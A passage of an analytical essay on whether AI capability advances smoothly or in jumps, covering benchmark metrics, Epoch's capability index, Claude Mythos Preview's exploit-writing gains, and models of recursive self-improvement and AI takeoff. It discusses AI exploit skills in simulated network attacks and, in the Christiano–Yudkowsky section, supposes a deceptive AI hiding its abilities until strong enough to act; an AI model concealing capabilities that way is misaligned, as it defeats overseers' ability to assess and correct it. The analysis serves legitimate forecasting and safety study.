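Their experiment on trained models is less convincing. They gave nine models 23 problems, six of which required two numbers each. Eight models got none of the six fully right, and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B got them all. Alpay and Alakkad attribute the gap to the requirement that both numbers be correct. Yet with partial credit, the other eight models still earned at most 1 point out of 6, and Qwen3 earned 6. Requiring two correct numbers is not strict enough to make a smooth improvement look like that large a gap. By Alpay and Alakkad's own proposed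 test, a jump in the continuous score would be evidence of a real discontinuity.

Alpay and Alakkad's experiment does not establish that such a jump occurred. It used only six questions, and its nine models came from different developers and did not form a single series of growing models. Alpay and Alakkad call the experiment small and say it is not evidence for their theorems. The mathematics shows that a pass mark can make gradual gains look like a sudden jump, but data are needed to tell whether that happened in a particular case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

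### Skill, score and consequence

Some pass marks reflect a real all-or-nothing outcome. An exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, either works or does not, so an attacker who completes 19 of 20 necessary steps still fails. Partial credit would accurately measure the model's progress but not the danger to the victim.

Delegation also has a threshold, and crossing it can change a decision abruptly without making a large difference to output. Suppose a job takes an employee 60 minutes, instructing a model and checking its work takes 20, and the employee has to redo the job whenever the model fails. Delegating saves time only if the model succeeds more than a third of the time. In the five-year example above, delegating takes an average of 69 minutes in the fourth year and 58 or 59 in the fifth. It therefore first saves time in the fifth year, but by less than two minutes.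 Employees who can check faster would have switched sooner.

So a jump can occur in the underlying skill, in the score or in the practical consequence, and one does not guarantee the others. A 20-step cyberattack is a hard case, because two very different histories end with the same model:

| What changes | Every step improves from 80% to 95% | Nineteen steps are already at 95%, and the model learns the missing one |
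|---|---|---|
| Underlying skill | Gradual improvement everywhere | One step goes from 0% to 95%, and the average goes from 90% to 95% |
| Score on a single attempt | From 1% to 36% | From 0% to 36% |
| Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | From 69% to almost 100% | From 0% to almost 100% |

If every step improves gradually, the score makes progress look more sudden than it is. An attacker who could try 100 times without being caught was already dangerous when the benchmark score was 1%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but the general point holds for any attack that is easy to repeat.

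If one step was missing, the jump is real at every level, and retries would not have helped before that step became possible. A smooth metric then misleads in the opposite direction, because someone who tracks only the average success rate per step sees a gain of about 5 points and misses the one change that made the attack possible. Results for each step would distinguish the two histories, but the overall score and the average can both hide what happened.

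### Missing measurements and changed tests

Large gaps between measurements also make progress look abrupt. In early 2023, OpenAI offered outside researchers GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Any ability that improved gradually between the last two sizes, which differ 26-fold, would have looked like a single step.

Infrequent releases can also distort when progress appears to happen. The months-ahead calculation subtracts the time since the previous record, so bundling alone should not distort it, but delays can. Suppose a company's internal score rises by 5 points a month. It finishes a model that scores 80 in month 12 but doesn't release it until month 18. In month 19 it finishes a model that scores 115 and releases it immediately. The public sees 35 points, or seven months of progress, arrive in one month. The new model appears six months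 ahead of trend because the company held back the previous one for six months.

A change in the test can produce a jump with no change in the model. Berti and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2023) tested four model families on 22 tasks and found that nearly all the supposed emergent abilities disappeared when the prompt contained no solved examples. Those models are old, and the result may not hold for current ones. But prompts still matter, and an ability can seem to appear long after release when users find a better prompt.

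The software around a model can also affect its score. A harness is the program that gives a model its task, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember. Suppose testers run the same model twice in one day on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It scores 60% with the benchmark's standard harness and 95% with one that the model's developer designed to help it keep track of earlier moves.

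Those 35 points are a difference between harnesses, so they don't count as progress over time. The 60% is the figure to compare with other models' scores on the standard harness. The 95% shows what the model can do with its developer's tools, and it may matter more to a customer who has access to them. Comparing an earlier model's standard score with the 95% would wrongly attribute the whole rise to an advance in the model.

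### Checks for a claimed jump

*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) treats emergence as a property of a model, task, metric and prompt together, and Zhao recommends varying the last three before accepting a claim. With the problems above, that suggests these questions:

1. What is on the horizontal axis? A sharp rise with model size says little about months ahead of trend until someone adds the dates.
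2. Does the jump remain when someone rescores the same answers with partial credit or probabilities? The alternative metric has to measure the skill in question, and the test needs enough questions to detect rare successes.
3. Did both models have the same harness, tools, prompts, number of attempts and computing budget? If not, rerun the older model with the new set-up.
4. How many models or checkpoints lie between the two points, and when did the developer finish each one?
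5. Do the results look the same for each step and each level of difficulty? Zhao notes that improvement on hard questions can hide behind stagnation on easy ones, and an index of many benchmarks, such as the ECI, can blur a jump in any one of them.
6. Would another training run give the same result? Outsiders can seldom find out, which is a reason for caution about a single model.
7. Which real decision or danger changes at the threshold, and did anyone name that threshold before seeing the score? For an attack, the answer should include how many attempts the attacker gets.

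## What measurements of frontier models show

Leading models reach the top of the scale on most benchmarks within a few years, and on some within months, so no single benchmark covers the whole period from GPT-4 in 2023 to the models of late 2026. The ECI covers it by combining results from many benchmarks into one record.

### How the index puts models and benchmarks on one scale

The method comes from Ho and colleagues. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, in the same units, and assumes that

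score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose α is 4. A model 0.55 units below the difficulty, which is about a year of progress, scores 10%, and a model 0.55 units above it scores 90%. After another year of progress the score is 99%, and the benchmark has little left to measure.

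The method can compare models that have not taken the same tests. If models A and B have both taken one benchmark, and B and C another, B links A with C. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula reproduces the known scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models. They left release dates out of the calculation, so it did not assume the steady rise over time that they found.

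Only the difference between C and D affects the predicted score, so Epoch has to choose a zero point and a unit. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one original unit equal to about 24 points.

A single score for overall capability doesn't show where a model is specialised. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. An index with more coding tests would therefore tend to favour Anthropic's models.

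In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals more than five months of progress at the recent rate. Epoch calculates the interval by recomputing the index from resampled data. The interval does not account for leaked answers or for the difference between test questions and real work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch set their scores to define the scale.

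Error bars from different sources are not comparable. Ho and colleagues' bars show how far a score can move before the overall fit becomes 5% worse. Anthropic's bars come from recalculating its own version of the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks.

### A faster trend since 2024

The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, came out in September 2024. Since then the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

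Epoch had already found a change of pace with another method, using data up to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which Epoch calls a 90% acceleration. When Epoch resampled the data, the later rate was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one, and the date ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. The bent line scored better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised its extra complexity. Epoch did not test a smooth exponential curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

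Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves by how well each predicts later data. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. These three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily use those checks in training. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it covers only about a year before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

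The 2025 analysis could not have detected a jump, because it fitted two lines that had to meet. If the data do jump, the bend in such a fit tends to come early so that the second line can reach the points after the jump. This may be why the best-fitting date for the bend is five months before the first reasoning models.

Epoch's September 2026 trend lines give a rough estimate of the jump. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a gap of about nine months of progress at the old rate. OpenAI's o1, released that December, scored 142.7, which was above the old trend's 90% range for the next record and about 16 months ahead of the non-reasoning line. Part of that lead comes from the faster trend that had already begun, and the old line looks slow partly because Epoch drew it with hindsight. Even so, the arrival of reasoning models is a better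 candidate for a discontinuity in general capability than any single release since.

METR's time horizons also show faster progress. In the data Epoch used, the horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4 to 137 minutes for GPT-5 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch dates a 40% acceleration in this series to October 2024. METR's January 2026 table put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. These rates correspond to about seventeenfold and less than fourfold growth per year. In March 2026, METR lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% after finding a problem in its analysis.

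The series has become less useful for the most capable models. Opus 4.5's interval already ran from under two hours to about twenty. In May 2026 METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expected the true figure to be about 40 hours, based on how closely METR's results had followed Anthropic's index. The longest task in METR's collection takes 30 hours. The horizon at 80% success, which Todd expected to be about 6 hours, would be easier to measure.

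### How hard a change of pace is to detect

Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method would detect an acceleration. They generated benchmark scores from invented histories in which progress sped up at a known date, then used the method to estimate the models' capabilities and the date of the change from the scores alone. With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

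Detection time depended far more on noise than on the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half to four times the normal level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, while a fourfold acceleration was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold one. Detection also took longer when only a quarter of the models sped up. For the same reason, an acceleration at one company would be harder to see in an index of the whole industry.

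The method also gave false alarms on an average of 38% of invented histories with no acceleration, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At that average rate, if a real acceleration occurred in one period out of ten and the method always caught it, it would raise 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones in 100 periods, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

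On real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95. This was just short of the twofold threshold in their tests, so the detector would not have flagged it. The stronger evidence for a break is that the faster pace has lasted for two years, a sustained change that can't be inferred from one impressive model.

### Mythos Preview and general capability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. Epoch's September table has no general score for the model, so estimates rely either on Anthropic's version of the index, which uses the company's internal benchmark results, or on attempts to reconstruct the public version.

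Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the report of test results published with the model, compares the slope of the company's progress before and after a chosen break. The later slope is 1.86 times the earlier one if the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 4.3 times if it is at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The claim that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two comes from the second ratio.

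Both ratios imply about the same amount of progress. At 1.86 times the old pace, the 4.4 months since Opus 4.5 amount to 8.2 months of progress, which puts Mythos Preview almost four months ahead. At 4.3 times, the two months since Opus 4.6 amount to 8.6, a lead of about six and a half months. "Eight months in two" makes this second lead sound more dramatic, and that lead depends on the most favourable break.

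Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 gives a simpler comparison. A straight line through eight of the company's models, ending with Opus 4.6, rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 is 1.0 point above it, less than one month ahead and within the error bars.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos and conceded that it trailed Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). This shows that the company's regular models had not moved to a faster trend, but it does not refute the measurement for Mythos Preview. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes the difference to Mythos's greater size. Todd estimates from Mythos's price that it is about five times larger, and points out that a company cannot keep increasing training compute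 at that rate. If this explanation is right, Mythos Preview was a jump in the level of capability, and later models will not necessarily improve as fast.

Anthropic's own trend is also the wrong baseline for a claim about the whole frontier. OpenAI or Google held every ECI record from September 2024 until the Mythos announcement. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day, scored 156.2. A month later, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6. Part of Anthropic's gain therefore came from catching up to scores a competitor had already reached.

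*How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, makes this comparison with the rest of the industry in three ways:

| Method | Estimated ECI score | Months ahead of trend | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that Epoch uses and Anthropic reported | 160.35 | About 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| The same, with a better coding test and a few additions | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Conversion from Anthropic's index | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

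The last figure may be slightly high. Todd had heard that Anthropic calibrated its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which inflated its scores.

Mythos Preview's largest lead over the trend, ten months, was on a faulty coding test. The test, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real software problems for models to repair. OpenAI had audited 138 of them and found material flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. A model that could solve only the sound problems would score at most 83.6%, but Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. It must have solved more than half of the problems that OpenAI considered flawed, which suggests that it had memorised some answers. Anthropic says memorisation was not the main reason for the model's gains on this family of tests. The lead was about three months on SWE-bench Pro, a separate and less contaminated test, and a little over one month on Humanity's Last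 Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on a test of work in a computer terminal.

Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is the greatest source of uncertainty in its measurement. Todd suspects that the company's index contains more coding and multi-step tasks, which he considers especially relevant to AI research. If he is right, both measurements can be sound, because Mythos Preview could be about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier pace on a coding-heavy set of tasks and only one or two months ahead of the industry on a broader set.

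Inconsistent dates also make the comparison less clear. *How good is Mythos?* dates other models from their general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement, when most people could not use it. Using a later date for Mythos Preview would reduce its lead by the length of the delay.

### Later models and the general trend

Todd suggested checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend, as a test of whether Mythos Preview marked the start of an acceleration. The table compares several record-setting models with Epoch's trend line for reasoning models. The final column divides each model's gap from that line by the line's slope.

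| Model | Release date | ECI score | Trend on that date | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.4 |
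| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 | About 1.5 |

Astra's score comes from Epoch's separate page on that model. Astra is the fairest test because it is the only model in the table that Epoch did not use to fit the line. Including the other models moved the line closer to them, so their distances from it are probably a little too small.

The 13 records used to fit the line typically fall within about 1.2 points of it, or one month of progress. Astra's gap of 1.7 points is about one and a half times that. Epoch's 90% range for a record on that date was 162.0 to 170.8, so a model would have had to be almost five months ahead of the line to exceed that range.

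Astra still looked like a leap at the time. Fable 5 had held the record in the public data for 2.8 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored lower, and by late August the record was about two months behind trend. Astra then raised it by 4.5 points in a day. That is 3.8 months of progress, one month more than the time since the previous record.

Anthropic's own comparisons show no sign of a steeper trend either. Anthropic (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In June it judged that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was on the expected trend in automated AI research and development. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated that model no more capable overall than Fable 5.

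Epoch estimated the trend at 15.5 points a year in its data to December 2025 and at 14 in its September 2026 data. The methods differ, so the lower figure is not evidence of a slowdown, but a lasting acceleration that began with Mythos Preview should have started to raise the estimate. Astra 6.2 and Fable 5.2 came too late to be included in these measurements.

Neither Mythos Preview nor any later model measured here is a discontinuity in general capability. These models are one or two months ahead of the industry trend, and models ordinarily scatter around the trend by about that much. The evidence for an acceleration in 2024 is much stronger, and a jump in capability may have accompanied it.

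### Exploit development

The case for a jump is stronger in computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit for it. It combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a cyber version of the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

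*How good is Mythos?*, written a month earlier, reached a very different result. It pooled the security tests then available and estimated that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. The 90th percentile for Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months.

Much of the disagreement comes from testers using different versions of Mythos Preview. Some early evaluations used a preliminary version that was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. The version that partners received in April was much stronger, and later tests of it gave different results.

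The choice of tests accounts for more of it. The blog post relied heavily on CyberGym, where a model receives a description of a known flaw and must make the program crash. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%, almost exactly on trend. But Epoch suspects that leading models have nearly reached the highest achievable score, because some descriptions are too vague and the instructions are unclear. If so, CyberGym could not measure a large lead. In another of the post's tests, from Microsoft, models write rules for detecting attacks, which is a defender's task. Epoch could add ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two newer tests on which models still had plenty of room to improve.

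The jump does not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. Mythos Preview made large gains both on ExploitGym, which gives credit only when a model gains full control of the program, and on ExploitBench, which awards points for each of 16 levels of access along the way.

Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147 but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a standard test from the crashes those flaws caused, with 250 trials and half marks for partial control. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so success did not mean that a model could break into an ordinary copy of Firefox. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits very reliably. Nearly all of its successes used the same two flaws, but it still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed the crashes caused by those two. In all, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while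 Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

In one of AISI's simulated network attacks, an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in 2. Opus 4.6 had never finished, but its best attempt had reached step 28, so the change from no successes to three exaggerates the improvement in skill.

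AISI concluded at the time that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The April version later completed a harder exercise, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had completed it. Epoch's figure of 7 months does not include the Cooling Tower result, because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed.

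The evidence does not establish a jump in the ability to find software flaws. Organisations that used Mythos Preview reported many more serious flaws in their software, but they were also spending much more on the search. Epoch knew of no benchmark that could still separate the best models on this skill alone. In curl, which is heavily audited and had already been checked by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview does seem better at judging which flaws are serious and at avoiding false reports, which saves human reviewers time.

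Later models have kept the lead in exploitation. Anthropic reports that in June Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. On a benchmark of complete attacks, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch's cyber index dates from June, so it does not measure any lead in months for Mythos 5.1 or Astra.

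Mythos Preview was therefore probably a discontinuity in exploit development. Even at the low end of Epoch's interval, it is three months ahead of trend, and the advance appears across several tests, including some that give partial credit. The size of the jump is much less certain, because the baseline covers little more than a year and many of the scores come from the developers. GPT-5.5 is also ahead of trend by a smaller margin, but its interval overlaps with that of Mythos Preview. Two strong releases in the same month could be separate jumps or the start of a faster trend, and distinguishing between these will require a longer series of comparable tests.

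## Arguments for and against larger jumps to come

Recent frontier models have stayed within a month or two of the industry's trend in general capability. That record can't settle whether a much larger jump is coming, because many people who expect one also expect ordinary progress until it happens. The arguments concern how inventions come about, how competitors behave, and what happens when AI systems do AI research.

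### Useful systems before transformative ones

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast advanced AI would change the world. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades. Yudkowsky thought the step from human-like AI to vastly superhuman AI might take between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later became the leading defender of the gradual view. Scott Alexander summarised Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

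Christiano's argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who can build an impressive system could probably have built a slightly worse one slightly earlier.
2. The slightly worse system would still be very useful.
3. When many companies can see that better systems earn more, they make each worthwhile improvement as soon as they can afford it.
4. So very useful AI will come before transformative AI, and no developer will leap from ordinary systems straight to world-changing ones.

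World output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Christiano predicts that it will double within four years (about 19% annual growth) before it ever doubles within one (100%). This path is gradual but still allows for very fast change. He gives about a one in three chance that growth will jump suddenly instead.

Yudkowsky objects mainly to the second premise. He argues that a system can contain almost all of its successor's ideas and still have almost none of its effect. He points out that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled 10% of its transactions a year earlier. He also doubts that gradual improvement would show up in output. Regulators might keep useful AI off the roads and out of hospitals for years, and a deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. In both cases, the AI's skill could grow smoothly while its effects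 arrived all at once.

An advance several years ahead of trend would be strong evidence against Christiano's view if well-funded rivals had all been trying to improve the same skill. The Go program AlphaGo beat earlier programs by a wide margin, but he thinks too few people were working on AI at the time to fill the gap. Mythos Preview is harder to reconcile with his view because its probable jump in writing exploits, though it put the model only months ahead of trend, happened in a crowded industry. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for that skill, which exposes a weakness in the third premise, because companies can compete only for improvements they foresee.

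### Missing insights and human evolution

Yudkowsky argues that some inventions do not work at all until the last necessary idea is in place. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew, rather than enlarging one that almost flew. The atomic bomb came from a new principle, and no weaker version came first to warn the world. If general intelligence also depends on a missing idea, the group that finds it could add computing power and quickly get far ahead of everyone else.

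Nuclear weapons show that such jumps happen, but the historical surveys suggest that they are uncommon. Alexander compares the situation to walking a thousand miles across a gently sloping plateau. There may be a cliff just out of sight, but predicting the largest cliff so far requires specific evidence. Yudkowsky's view also implies a long period when better AI does little to speed up AI research, followed by a system that can do all of it. Programmers already get substantial but partial help from AI, which is evidence against an all-or-nothing threshold.

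His other main example is human evolution. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first made little difference to the world, while the second led to mathematics, cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in design can sometimes produce an enormous gain in general ability. The step to humans took about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals spread. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, though Alexander calls this conversion very forced.

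Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities could go unused for millions of years, until circumstances made them worth having. AI companies, by contrast, are looking for such gains and would take an easy one immediately. Yudkowsky answers that evolution was not selecting humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could also build reactors.

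AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and shared inventions. If so, comparing brains exaggerates the jump. If evidence showed that individual humans, without what they learn from others, are only modestly better than apes at the relevant tasks, it would undermine Yudkowsky's example. Christiano's reply would be undermined by evidence of a large individual advantage in something evolution had long been selecting for. For now, the example shows that sudden gains in generality are possible, but it is little evidence of how likely they are when thousands of engineers are looking for them.

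In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that the two sides replace their competing analogies with explicit curves. Each side's curve would show how much additional ability it expects from using existing ability to make further improvements, and each side would say which historical observations would refute its curve.

### A single algorithm, thresholds and copies

AI Impacts reviewed about a dozen arguments for a jump near artificial general intelligence (AGI) and found none that raised the chance above the low rate for technologies in general. It still considers the question open. Some of its objections can be compared with later events.

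One argument for larger jumps is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm. A simple technology might take only one or two steps to discover, and if it is also valuable, each step could be huge. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. Supporting the argument would require evidence both that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The nearest recent test is the arrival of reasoning models, a single broad technique that brought a large gain by the standards of the field but did not by itself produce general intelligence.

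A second argument is that steady progress can produce a sudden payoff when it crosses a threshold. For example, a steadily improving boat suddenly becomes able to reach the next island. AI Impacts responds with a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. If existing guns reach only 100 metres per second, manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to cross the threshold. Bullet speed then jumps, but value for money barely changes because the better gun costs so much more.

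This objection assumes that people know where the threshold is and can spend money to reach it. It is weaker for abilities that emerge as a by-product of general training, such as Mythos Preview's exploit skills, because nobody has to pay for those separately. Regular, large gains in value for money at such thresholds would be evidence against AI Impacts' position, whereas the threshold argument would be weakened if higher costs usually absorbed the gains.

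Developers can also copy a finished AI system onto many computers at little cost. AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but each already has a slightly worse one. Copying therefore makes the effect of a jump larger but doesn't cause the jump. A counterexample would be a case in which copying produced a discontinuity even though the previous version was nearly as good and equally widespread.

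AI Impacts also rejected the argument that AI would speed up its own development, because feedback loops are common and very few grow fast enough and last long enough to dominate everything around them. But it said quantitative models of the relationships involved could change its mind, and such models now exist, along with some data.

### When AI research speeds itself up

Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find still better algorithms. But people tend to find the easiest improvements first, which works against this loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples, a developer needs a third as much computing power to train a model of the same ability.

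A simplified version of their model is:

growth in the next cycle = s + R × growth in this cycle

Here s is the growth that comes from outside the loop, from hiring more people and buying more chips. R is the strength of the feedback, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. If s is 10% and growth starts at 10%, the results are:

| R | Growth in the first five cycles | While people and chips keep increasing | If they stop increasing |
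|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | No boost from feedback | Growth stops |
| 0.6 | 10%, 16%, 20%, 22%, 23% | Constant boost: growth levels off at 25% | Growth fades away |
| 1 | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | Steady acceleration | Growth stays at the rate it has reached |
| 1.4 | 10%, 24%, 44%, 71%, 109% | Runaway | Growth keeps rising |

AI can therefore make research much faster without causing runaway acceleration. With R at 0.6, progress speeds up to two and a half times its rate without feedback, then stops accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case in the bottom row, where progress speeds up even with no growth in people or chips. Full automation of research does not guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

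The equation also helps with a disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objects that a nuclear reactor behaves very differently when each neutron produces 1.001 new ones instead of 0.999. He is right in the long run, but after five cycles growth is 49.9% with R at 0.999 and 50.1% with R at 1.001. Neutrons go through thousands of cycles in a moment, while a new AI model takes months, so a slow rise in R past 1 would be hard to notice at first. A sudden break would require R to leap well above 1 or the cycles to become far shorter.

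Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Slow progress does not rule out that feedback has passed the threshold, and rapid progress does not prove it, since more money, chips or people can also speed up progress. The time it takes to build each new model limits how fast a runaway can go. If each cycle takes six months and multiplies the effect of an improvement by 1.4 (R = 1.4), that effect can at most about double each year, however much computing power the developer adds.

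### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate R by multiplying three quantities. The first is the return to research, or the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency from a 1% increase in research effort. They assume efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability, for which they use 6.5 on a scale based on the ECI, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. The third and least certain is how much each additional ECI point raises research productivity.

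For R to reach 1, each extra ECI point must make research about 15% more productive. A rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is 9%, which puts R at about 0.6. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a 9% gain per point would multiply research productivity by a little over three in a year, and a 15% gain would multiply it by about seven. On this estimate, feedback is already considerable but not strong enough to sustain itself.

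Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported working 1.4 to 2 times as fast with AI, while Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives a self-reported gain of roughly fourfold. Over a 15-point rise in the ECI, a fourfold gain would work out to about 10% per point and a twofold gain to about 5%. Favaro and Clark (2026), of Anthropic, report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, because AI makes it easy to write more of them.

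Faster coding also does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If experiments still have to wait for chips, programmers who finish their code sooner will spend more time waiting. Research on how easily extra labour can substitute for experimental computing power is inconclusive.

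The conclusion depends just as much on how fast algorithms have been improving. Published estimates range from 2.5-fold a year, for pre-training at frontier scale, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. Keeping the other assumptions the same gives:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain per ECI point needed for R = 1 | R if the actual gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|
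| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.7 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.2 |

With the tenfold estimate, feedback would already be self-sustaining. The table assumes that research effort triples each year, and faster growth in effort would mean a lower return and a lower R. Effort may be growing faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out of their main estimate because nobody outside the companies knows how much of total research spending AI coding represents.

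The 9% is therefore a better reason to monitor the loop closely than to believe a runaway is far away. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, and their model allows self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They ask companies to publish the growth of algorithmic efficiency, their spending on each research input, and how much AI contributes to technical advances. A company could test the effect directly by giving randomly chosen research teams a more capable model and comparing how much each team achieves.

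If algorithmic progress failed to speed up despite much greater use of capable AI in research, that would count against strong feedback. If it kept speeding up while staff and computing power stayed the same, that would count strongly in favour. A steeper benchmark trend would not be enough to show strong feedback, because developers are also adding people and chips.

### Why a runaway might be narrow or short

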